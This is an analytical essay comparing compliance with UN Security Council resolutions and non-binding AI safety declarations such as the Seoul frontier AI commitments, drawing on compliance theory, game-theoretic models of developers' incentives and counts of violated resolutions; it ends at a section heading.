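# What unenforced UN resolutions show about whether non-binding AI declarations will be honoured

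## The two kinds of instrument and the argument that connects them

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body to which UN members have given primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its decisions legally bind every UN member, but states have left many of them unimplemented, often where the state concerned is powerful or has a powerful ally. Since 2019, governments have also produced texts on artificial intelligence (AI) that create no legal duty. They have agreed on principles, issued joint declarations at summits and announced safety pledges by the companies that build the most capable systems.

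Some people argue that if states disregard binding Security Council decisions, governments and companies are unlikely to honour non-binding promises about AI. Testing that prediction requires knowing how the Council adopts resolutions, which parts of them are binding, and what would count as keeping an AI promise.

### How the Council adopts a resolution

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, and the draft can still pass with nine votes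 in favour, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

Two votes from 2026 illustrate the rule. In March Russia proposed a text urging all parties to stop military activities in the Middle East. CGTN (2026) reported that it got four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. The United States voted against it, but the draft would have failed anyway, so the US vote was not a veto under the usual counting rule, which is set out in the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015). In April a draft on the safety of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz got eleven votes in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

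No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes one such meeting. The permanent members explain themselves in public, but the meeting does not overturn the veto.

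### What makes a resolution binding

Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Lawyers and diplomats have argued for decades about which passages of a resolution are decisions in this sense. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under it the Council mostly makes recommendations. Chapter VII covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. Once the Council finds that one of these exists, it may impose sanctions under Article 41 or use armed force under Article 42.

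*Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study of decades of practice by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, shows that Chapter VII resolutions usually contain some non-binding language, and that the Council has also imposed obligations without naming the chapter. This contradicts the common belief that a resolution binds if it mentions Chapter VII and otherwise does not. For example, the Council left Chapter VII out of Resolution 1695 (2006) because China had strong reservations about citing it, but the resolution still demanded that North Korea suspend its ballistic missile programme, and the British and Japanese representatives both described it as binding.

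The verb at the head of each paragraph is usually the best guide.

| Verb | Usual reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "decides" | Binding when it imposes a measure on states | Sanctions on Iran, resolution 1737 (2006) |
| "demands", "requires" | Binding if the context supports it | North Korean missiles, resolution 1695 (2006) |
| "calls upon", "endorses" | Unclear; depends on context | Vigilance over trade finance for Iran, resolution 1803 (2008), which Security Council Report reads as non-mandatory |
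| "urges", "invites" | Not binding | Cooperation with sanctions experts in Côte d'Ivoire, resolution 1782 (2007) |

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, offered a test for the unclear cases in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. The test is to examine the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other relevant circumstances. The Court also held that the Council can bind states without acting under Chapter VII. It reasoned that Articles 48 and 49 already oblige members to carry out enforcement measures, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered nothing else.

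France and the United Kingdom rejected this, arguing that the Council can bind members only after it has formally found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The United Kingdom had argued the opposite before the same court in 1949, during its dispute with Albania. Only the Council can interpret its resolutions authoritatively, so the question keeps coming up, most prominently in 2024 over resolution 2728 on Gaza.

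Drafting has become more explicit since the Cold War. Security Council Report's *October 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013) found that 10 of the 37 resolutions of 1990 were under Chapter VII, while 32 of the 53 in 2012 referred to it. Even so, a single resolution can contain a binding sanction, an ambiguous call and several plain requests, so it makes sense to compare individual demands. A government that ignores a paragraph beginning with "urges" has ignored a recommendation, which is legally closer to an AI declaration than to a Council decision.

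### Who carries a resolution out

The Council has no army or police force. The drafters of the Charter expected members to provide troops through special agreements under Article 43, but no state has ever concluded one. Sanctions take effect through the laws, customs services and banks of individual countries. In 2026, China and Pakistan organised an informal Council meeting on unimplemented resolutions. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Bridging the Implementation Gap*, a senior UN official said there that the success of the fifteen sanctions regimes then in place rested with member states.

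The head of Security Council Report, one of two outside speakers at the meeting, said that sanctions suffer from uneven enforcement, limited capacity and disagreement among states about their purpose, rather than from a lack of information. Resolutions that respond to a sudden crisis, such as those calling for a ceasefire or aid access, rarely include any arrangement for monitoring. The other speaker, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, added that Council members often trade such arrangements away during negotiations to get a text adopted. He thought the biggest obstacle was that governments and armed groups refuse to comply. He said that many of them believe they can ignore the Council with impunity, and that "they are often right".

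Gowan's remark is an experienced observer's judgement and gives no rate of failure, but it distinguishes two explanations that a list of unimplemented resolutions does not. Some states lack the means to comply, while others have the means and choose not to. Only the refusals bear on the forecast about AI, because the leading AI companies and governments have the means to comply.

### How the veto shapes the record

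By 7 April 2026, permanent members of the Security Council had cast 320 vetoes in public votes, blocking 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws keep this tally on the companion website to their standard handbook on Council procedure. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of the vetoes, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. Sixty concerned applications for UN membership, and the other 260 concerned peace and security.

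Permanent members have used the veto to block texts about their own conduct. *Security Council*, the list of vetoed drafts from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, includes Soviet vetoes over Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, American ones over Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and Russian ones over Ukraine in 2022. Members have also used the veto to shield others. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, counted 58 draft resolutions vetoed since 2000. Almost two thirds concerned either the Middle East including the Palestinian question (19) or Syria (18). The United States vetoed 17 of the 19, and Russia vetoed all 18 on Syria.

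The Charter contains a partial check. Under Article 27(3), a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), states often observed this rule until about 1951 but have very rarely done so since 1960, and the permanent members have long ignored it. So powerful states have let a binding rule lapse with no evident legal consequences for themselves. The rule is narrow because it does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, and states disagree about what counts as a "dispute".

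A veto can also weaken a demand that the Council made years earlier. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the revived UN sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that the draft had eleven votes and that Western envoys accused the two states of shielding Iran. Russia argued that the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025, so the meeting had no legal basis. China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and on later American strikes. The Western states and Russia therefore disagreed about whether Iran was breaching a UN obligation or no longer had one.

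The threat of a veto can be enough to make sponsors withdraw or dilute a draft. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto", and veto statistics don't count it. A formal veto can also weaken a text that the Council goes on to adopt. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American draft on Ukraine, one of which would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The Council then adopted the draft without them as resolution 2774, which called for a swift end to the war.

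This affects any attempt to count compliance. The UN's own voting dataset, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2024), covers resolution 1 to resolution 2815 of January 2026 and leaves out drafts that failed. A researcher who starts from adopted resolutions will find many demands on armed groups, weak states and protected states (those with a permanent member willing to block measures against them), but few that single out a permanent member. The targets of the missing drafts would probably have defied them, so the adopted record may overstate compliance with the Council's demands. It may also contain demands on protected states that passed only because the protector expected them to have little effect. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

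The gap matters for AI because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members. The Council's record offers little direct evidence of how either responds to a binding demand aimed at it alone. General duties are a partial exception, since the Council's requirement that all states keep missile technology from reaching North Korea also bound the permanent members, which had voted for the text. The General Assembly has also made demands of permanent members, for instance that Russia return Ukrainian children it had transferred or deported, but those resolutions are recommendations.

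### Three families of AI instrument

AI texts without legal force fall into three families, which differ mainly in who makes the promise.

**Principles agreed by governments.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The principles are mainly for the governments that adhere to them. The text also calls on companies and other bodies that build or use AI to follow the principles, although those bodies did not adopt it.

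**Summit declarations.** Governments including those of the United States and China issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023. It is addressed to the governments themselves. Companies took part in the summit but did not sign the declaration.

**Company pledges made to governments.** On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary commitments agreed to by sixteen organisations, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France, explaining how it would test for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. The companies also agreed to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks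 below those thresholds.

The Seoul commitments are loosely worded, as Council resolutions often are, which makes it hard to judge whether a company has kept them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". The text also says a company's approach "may evolve in the future", provided the company explains the change publicly. A company that relaxes its framework and publishes its reasons has arguably kept to the letter of the pledge.

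The Council often makes demands of a government that opposed the resolution and had no vote on it, whereas the signatories of the Bletchley and Seoul texts chose to sign and could decline anything they found too demanding. Compliance should therefore be easier for the signatories, though possibly because they promised less.

### The argument in steps

With the two kinds of instrument in view, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

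1. Binding Security Council resolutions fail where power protects the addressee, whether the power is its own or a protector's.
2. AI declarations and pledges lack even the legal force of those resolutions.
3. The states and companies that lead in AI are powerful.
4. So they will not keep AI promises that are costly to them.

The argument is that if law does not restrain the powerful, a promise without legal force will restrain them even less. But the lack of legal force matters only if such force makes compliance more likely. If it makes no difference, AI pledges should be honoured about as often as Security Council resolutions.

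The third premise covers two sorts of power. The United States and China have vetoes, armies and large markets. A company has none of these, so the parallel holds only if something else protects it, such as a home government that does not want to restrain it.

The conclusion applies only to commitments that require giving up something of value, such as a release date or, in the UN's case, territory. A shallow commitment is a promise to do what one would have done anyway, or could do with little sacrifice. The Seoul text contains both kinds. A large company can easily publish a policy document, but withholding a finished model while competitors release theirs could be a major sacrifice. Whether a company publishes its framework on time or misses the deadline through neglect is therefore little evidence for or against the argument.

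### Uptake, compliance and effect

People who say that an AI pledge "worked" may mean uptake, compliance or effect. Uptake is signing or endorsing a text, whether or not conduct follows. Compliance is conduct that matches the text, whatever the reason. Effect is the compliance that would not have happened without the text.

Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul commitments on the day they were announced. A signatory that published a safety framework before the French summit complied with that part of the pledge. Anthropic, one of the sixteen, had published such a policy in September 2023, eight months before it signed, so its compliance is not evidence that the pledge had an effect. An effect is more plausible for a company that had no policy before Seoul and published one shortly afterwards, though pressure from customers or the prospect of regulation could have produced the same document.

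The distinction also applies to the UN. At the 2026 meeting on unimplemented resolutions, the head of Security Council Report said that the Council's system for monitoring the use of children in war had contributed to the release of more than 220,000 children over three decades. The number of releases measures how much conduct moved in the direction the Council wanted. To measure the system's effect, one would have to estimate how many of those children armed groups would have released anyway, as wars ended or commanders struck local deals. Similarly, a government can fall well short of a demand and still behave better than it would have without one, but a simple tally of met and unmet demands would count that case as a failure.

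## Theories of why promises between states are kept or broken

The main scholarly dispute about why states keep their promises dates from the 1990s and concerned treaties, which are legally binding but, like Security Council resolutions, seldom have anyone to enforce them. Some scholars argued that states usually intend to comply and fall short for practical reasons. Others argued that states comply so often because they rarely promise anything difficult. Both views imply that governments will generally keep easy AI pledges, but they differ on whether governments will keep difficult ones.

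### The managerial view

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that a broken treaty is usually a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. They assumed that states generally tend to comply, and admitted that nobody could verify this. A researcher measuring compliance would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test.

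They thought the assumption plausible for several reasons. Recalculating costs and benefits takes time and expertise, so officials tend to follow an existing rule until circumstances change. States need not join treaties that conflict with their interests, and long negotiations tend to produce a text the parties can accept. Officials also regard treaties as law and feel some obligation to obey them.

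Chayes and Chayes usually blamed non-compliance on vague wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change takes. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of each country. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which this wording arguably allowed. Capacity was the problem under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help.

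To address these causes of non-compliance, Chayes and Chayes recommended clearer rules, technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes and more openness about what each state is doing. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also thought a treaty could survive a good deal of violation, much as American highways function with average speeds about ten miles an hour over the limit. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, in what many considered a deliberate breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

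The theory emphasises both consent, which is stronger for AI pledges, and legal obligation, which is stronger for Council resolutions. It gives no rule for weighing one against the other, so it doesn't settle which kind of text states and companies should honour more.

To support their view that wilful violation is rare, Chayes and Chayes cited a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. In two hundred years of American foreign relations, he found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question. This could mean that the United States usually wanted to keep its word, or that it seldom promised anything inconvenient.

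### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Whether a promise needs enforcement depends on what each party gains by breaking it. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do, so once they have settled on an option, nobody gains by abandoning it alone. For instance, airlines benefit from common air-traffic procedures, and an airline that invented its own would mainly endanger itself. A non-binding text can be enough in such cases because the parties only need to know what to expect of each other.

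In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Tariffs are a standard example. A government can gain politically by protecting its own producers whether or not its trading partner does the same, but both countries may lose if both do it. Exchanging promises does not remove either government's incentive to defect.

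The temptation to cheat can weaken when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, because each can retaliate against another that cheats or stop trusting it. According to Xinyuan Dai, this repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In the model, an institution helps by telling members who has complied. The other members must still be willing to act on that information.

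### The enforcement reply

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties but disputed the conclusion that punishment matters little. In their example, a school board member attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they will rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to keep violating.

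A fair comparison of treaties therefore has to account for how demanding each one is. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow commitments require little change from states.

Their tariff model shows why depth and punishment go together. Two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion, and if one country cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a number of periods, n. The treaty holds only if cheating doesn't pay:

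gain from cheating once ≤ treaty benefit per period × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here δ is the value of a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now, set at 0.95 in the model. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer. A 5 percent cut needs a suspension of two periods. A permanent suspension deprives the cheat of the equivalent of nineteen periods of treaty benefits, and even that cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the preferences built into the model, but the relationship between the depth of an agreement and the length of suspension it needs holds for any prisoner's dilemma in which the gain from cheating grows faster than the shared benefit.

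The history of arms control partly fits this theory. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II reduced launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. START, however, cut warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that deep agreements of this kind exist, but they doubted that these cuts were as deep as they look, because the cuts would have to be compared with the plans of a Soviet state that no longer existed.

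Trade is a better test because its rules became stricter over time. When governments agreed to deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that had lost a dispute to block retaliation. The enforcement view predicts this, and it is hard to explain why governments would have made the change if punishment were irrelevant.

Downs and colleagues also gave examples of violations that vague texts and weak capacity cannot explain. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set limits in tons, which the United States and Japan were both able to measure. The United States still converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced.

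Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. The managerial school says this shows the value of clear rules that are easy to check. Downs and colleagues replied that ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The reform made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so the case cannot show which change mattered more.

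Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that outside coercion may displace the parties' own reasons for cooperating, and suggest that the same could happen between states. If so, adding penalties to an agreement that already works through trust or mutual benefit could make it less effective.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind

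Governments have several reasons to leave penalties out of an agreement, even if penalties make promises more credible. An informal agreement lets them avoid a formal, visible national pledge and the political obstacles of ratification. They can conclude it quickly or quietly, and change or renounce it later. Governments use informal agreements even for major issues, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

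A text can be soft because it creates a weak obligation, uses imprecise language or gives no outside body the power to interpret and apply it. Each kind of softness makes it easier for parties with different interests to agree, leaves them more freedom to act and gives them room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop.

Governments that expect occasional breaches may prefer a less binding agreement even when they mean to keep it. Penalties between states often hurt the state that imposes them, as when a country raises tariffs on goods that its own consumers buy. A more binding agreement deters more violations, but each one that still happens does more damage to the member states as a whole.

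A text's non-binding status is weak evidence about its signatories' intentions. Governments might choose a non-binding AI declaration because the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules, or because they want to be able to abandon their commitments easily, and the document would look much the same either way.

Weak agreements can lead to stronger ones. Chayes and Chayes pointed to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a treaty that required little beyond cooperation in research and the exchange of information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 1990 its members had agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues read the same history less favourably, noting that most of the reduction in emissions came before the Protocol's ratification. The stricter promises may therefore have followed a change that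 was already under way.

### A worked example

The enforcement view can be reduced to a rule for a developer, the company that builds the AI model. The developer keeps a pledge when

cost of keeping it < chance of detection × loss if caught

A developer caught breaking a pledge might lose customers, staff or government contracts, or face stricter regulation. Suppose the chance of being caught is 50% and the resulting loss would be $150 million, so the expected loss is $75 million. The developer would then keep a pledge to publish a safety report that costs $5 million to prepare, but break a pledge to delay a risky model if the delay would cost $100 million.

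If detection rises to 0.9, perhaps because outside inspectors gain access, the expected loss becomes 135 and the developer accepts the delay. The break-even point is a detection chance of two thirds, because two thirds of 150 is 100. If detection stays at 0.5, the loss from being caught would have to rise above 200 for the developer to accept the delay.

Detection achieves little unless others react to it. If the developer stood to lose only 60, it would release the model even knowing it would be caught. Downs and colleagues doubted transparency as a remedy for this reason.

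The calculation changes again if the pledge also binds a rival, because much of the cost of a delay may come from customers leaving for a competitor. The table shows the developer's earnings before any penalty, and the same figures apply to the rival.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 120 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 160 | 100 |

Without a penalty for releasing, the developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. The developer earns 40 more by releasing than by delaying if the rival delays, and 100 more if the rival releases, so it releases either way. The rival has the same incentives, so both release and earn 100 each, although each would have earned 120 if both had delayed.

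Breaking the pledge now carries an expected loss of 75. If the rival delays, a developer earns 85 by releasing and 120 by delaying, so it delays. If the rival releases, the developer earns 25 by releasing and nothing by delaying, so it releases too. The same moderate penalty thus turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each company will keep its pledge if it is confident that the other will. A rule that reliably binds the rival provides that confidence. At a detection chance of 0.9, the developer would delay whatever the rival did.

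These numbers are based on the assumption that falling behind hurts a developer more than getting ahead helps it. If being the only company to release were worth an extra 100, binding the rival would not change the developer's decision at the lower detection rate. The agreement also has to bind every important rival, because a single company outside it can bring back much of the loss from waiting.

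Under this rule, a powerful state, or one with a powerful protector, expects to lose less if it is caught defying the Security Council. Legal force helps if it makes violations more likely to be detected, increases the loss from being caught or gives officials a sense of duty, which the rule leaves out. Legal force adds little to the loss when nobody will enforce the Council's decision, so the lack of it weakens an AI pledge less than it may seem to. The managerial objection is that organisations don't recalculate whether each promise is worth keeping. A company whose staff routinely test models before release may continue to do so, at least for a while, after testing is no longer in its interest.

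### Evidence on what treaties achieve

Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, tried to measure effect directly. In a review that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, they gathered the existing quantitative studies of treaties involving more than two countries. Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to pool the results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

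Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that pooled studies showed consistent benefits only for treaties on trade and finance. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, they report, including an association with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

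Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice associated with better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result of searching through many factors.

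This supports the enforcement school, though less than it first appears to. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement clause, perhaps because trading partners can punish each other without one. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it took to the world trade body, according to Downs and colleagues. Alternatively, many of these treaties may serve the parties' interests well enough to need little enforcement. The review also compares treaties that differ in many other ways. For example, governments that accept penalties may have been more serious about the goal from the beginning.

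The timing of treaties' effects is more encouraging for texts without legal force. Studies that measured a treaty's impact at signing found larger effects than those that measured it at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman took this as a sign that negotiation, public attention and contact between officials may matter more than the legal process. A non-binding declaration can provide all three. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the change would have happened without the treaty. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also had better results, which suggests that an agreement among a few leading developers or governments would work better than a global declaration.

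The review covered only legally binding treaties, so it gives no direct estimate for AI pledges. A finding of no measurable effect can also result from weak studies. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that legal force makes much difference by itself. If binding treaties without penalties rarely produce a measurable change, non-binding texts may be only slightly less effective.

### Predictions for AI pledges

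Applied to the main kinds of promise in the Seoul commitments, the two theories lead to the following expectations.

| Pledge | Managerial view | Enforcement view |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Most developers comply, some of them late | Most comply, because it is cheap and an omission is easy to see |
| Test models for severe risks | Uneven at first, better as methods mature | Testing shrinks when it delays a release and outsiders cannot see the difference |
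| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Vague thresholds, because the science is uncertain | Vague or high thresholds, because precise ones could prove expensive |
| Withhold a model that exceeds a threshold | Usually kept if the threshold is clear | Broken or rewritten if rivals go ahead and the penalty is small |

High compliance with the pledge to publish would therefore not help anyone choose between the theories. Nor would vague thresholds, which both theories predict for different reasons. A better test is whether a capable developer keeps a clear promise when it has had time to prepare and would lose a lot by keeping it. If developers break such promises when competition intensifies, the managerial explanations of vagueness, incapacity and delay don't apply. If they keep them when outsiders could barely check and no penalty was expected, routine or a sense of obligation must influence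 them more than the enforcement view allows.

The theories also differ on whether compliance will improve over time. On the managerial view, it should improve as developers learn how to test their models and governments clarify what they want. On the enforcement view, it should get worse as the commercial value of an early release rises, unless penalties or the chance of detection rise too. Downs and colleagues also allowed that technology, prices or ideas could change the incentives themselves. They thought such changes had produced more cooperation between states than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. For AI, cheaper safety tests or customers who insist on them could turn a costly commitment into a shallow one, which developers would keep without the threat of a penalty.

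## Counts of how often Security Council demands are met

The enforcement view implies that states will often ignore burdensome demands when they expect little punishment. Researchers have tried to measure how often states ignore the Security Council by listing violated resolutions, scoring individual demands and judging the results of UN sanctions. The figures measure different things, and all the datasets include few powerful states.

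### A list of violated resolutions

In 2002, as the US government prepared to invade Iraq, it stressed the importance of enforcing the Council's resolutions. Stephen Zunes, a professor at the University of San Francisco, responded with a list of 88 resolutions that countries other than Iraq were violating. Iraq was violating another dozen or so. Foreign Policy in Focus, which published the list, noted that most of the governments on it were close American allies.

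Zunes included a resolution only if it told a particular government to do something or to stop doing something. He left out:

- resolutions that only condemned an action
- texts ambiguous enough to make a violation debatable, such as resolutions 242 and 338 on the Arab-Israeli conflict
- broad duties on all states, particularly where a key term has no clear definition, as with bans on harbouring terrorists
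- demands on rebel groups, secessionist governments and other non-state bodies
- demands that states had violated for years but that were moot by 2002

He also called the list partial, because some resolutions raised technical questions that he could not judge. Sorted by country, it looks like this.

| State | Resolutions | Share of the 88 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 32 | 36% | Jerusalem, settlements, deportations, military operations |
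| Turkey | 24 | 27% | Cyprus |
| Morocco | 16 | 18% | Western Sahara |
| Armenia | 4 | 5% | Withdrawal from Azerbaijani territory |
| Croatia | 4 | 5% | Rights and return of Serbs |
| Indonesia | 4 | 5% | Refugees and militias after East Timor's referendum |
| Sudan | 3 | 3% | Extradition of three suspects to Ethiopia |
| India and Pakistan | 1 | 1% | Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles |

Israel, Turkey and Morocco account for 72 of the 88 entries, or 82%. Because the list contains only violations, this is weak evidence that protection by a powerful friend lets a state ignore the Council. A better test would compare the share of demands that protected states ignored with the share that other states ignored, but Zunes did not record the demands that states met, so neither share can be calculated from his list. The Council may also have passed more resolutions on these three disputes than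 on others, which would produce more violations even if the states concerned were no more defiant than average.

The list is better evidence for the narrower claim that some states with powerful allies have defied the Council for decades. The oldest resolution on it, from 1968, called on Israel to reverse measures that changed the legal status of Jerusalem. According to Zunes, Israel was still violating it 34 years later.

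Some entries depend on how one assigns blame. Zunes listed ten of the 24 Turkish entries under both Turkey and Cyprus. In several resolutions on Western Sahara, the Council asked "the two parties" to cooperate, meaning Morocco and the Polisario Front, the territory's independence movement. Zunes excluded non-state bodies, so these entries count against Morocco alone, whatever the Polisario Front did.

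The list also mixes binding and non-binding demands. One entry concerns a resolution that only urged Morocco to sign an agreement on the legal status of UN forces. Another concerns a resolution in which the Council used the ambiguous phrase "calls upon" to ask India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Anyone using the list to argue that states ignore even binding law would first have to remove entries like these.

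Leaving out moot cases removes evidence that states defy the Council and evidence that they eventually do what it asks. Zunes's examples are South Africa's occupation of Namibia, Indonesia's of East Timor and Israel's of southern Lebanon. In each case the state defied the Council for years and then left as the Council had asked, though perhaps for other reasons. Zunes wrote that the United States had helped to block enforcement in most of the moot cases.

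### Why 7% is not a rate of violation

The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, and the last one on Zunes's list is number 1435, so it had passed 1,435 by then. Adding the Iraqi cases to the list gives about 100 violated resolutions, or 7% of those passed. Zunes estimated that including the moot cases would double his total, which would raise the share to about 13%.

Many resolutions contain no demand on any particular state, so the other 93% can't all be counted as obeyed. The Council also uses resolutions to recommend new UN members or extend peacekeeping missions. If half of the 1,435 resolutions made a demand on a named state, the 100 violations would be 14% of that half. If only a fifth did, the share would be 35%.

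Repetition pushes the figure the other way. By Zunes's descriptions, more than half of the 88 entries at least partly restate an earlier demand. For example, he summarised resolution 1283 on Cyprus as reiterating resolution 1251, and resolution 1303 as reiterating both. The Council has little reason to repeat a demand that a state has already met, so unmet demands take up a disproportionate share of its resolutions.

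Suppose the Council makes ten demands, each in its own resolution. States meet nine of them at once, and the Council repeats the tenth in nine further resolutions without success. Counting by resolution would give a violation rate of 10 out of 19, or 53%, although states ignored only one of the ten demands.

The true rate could therefore be well above or well below 7%.

### Scoring individual demands

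The International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York, tried to solve some of these problems by assessing each demand separately. In *Understanding Compliance With UN Security Council Resolutions in Civil Wars*, Mikulaschek (2009) instructed the project's expert coders to score 1,531 demands on warring parties, which the Council had made in 367 resolutions on 25 civil wars between 1989 and 2003. Each resolution contained about four demands on average, so a single verdict on a whole resolution could hide a good deal of variation.

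In these counts, a demand is a numbered paragraph that asks an identifiable party to do something. A paragraph with several requests usually counts once, unless it sets them out as separate items or addresses them to different parties. Coders give each demand a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | Level of compliance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or marginal | The parties comply in almost no incidents, or with almost nothing of significance |
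| 2 | Medium low | They comply in a minority of incidents, or only with the less important parts |
| 3 | Medium high | They comply in a majority of incidents, or with the more important parts |
| 4 | Full or almost full | They comply in almost all incidents, or with almost everything significant |

The coders consider how complete, prompt and lasting the compliance is, and whether all the parties addressed took part. They score conduct over the six months after the resolution and again over two years. In one of Mikulaschek's examples, the parties fight on for six weeks after a demand for an immediate ceasefire and then stop for good. The coders could give that a 2, because the Council wanted the fighting to end at once. In another, the parties cooperate with a UN mission for sixteen months before returning to war, and the coders give them a 4 at six months and a 3 at two years.

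The two-year limit makes coders less likely to credit the Council with something that happened for unrelated reasons. It also means very late compliance counts as failure. If a state withdrew from a territory ten years after the Council first asked it to, every demand made in the first eight years would get the lowest score.

The database counts a repeated demand as a new one each time, as Zunes's list does, but it marks repetitions so that researchers can exclude them. The scores measure compliance, not the effect of the demands.

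The coders also rate the depth of each demand on a three-point scale. Mikulaschek adapted the concept of depth from Downs and colleagues to apply it to war. A demand is deep if complying with it could threaten a party's survival or its chance of winning when its enemies do not comply. A developer that delays a risky model while its rival releases one faces a similar commercial danger.

### What the civil-war data can show about power

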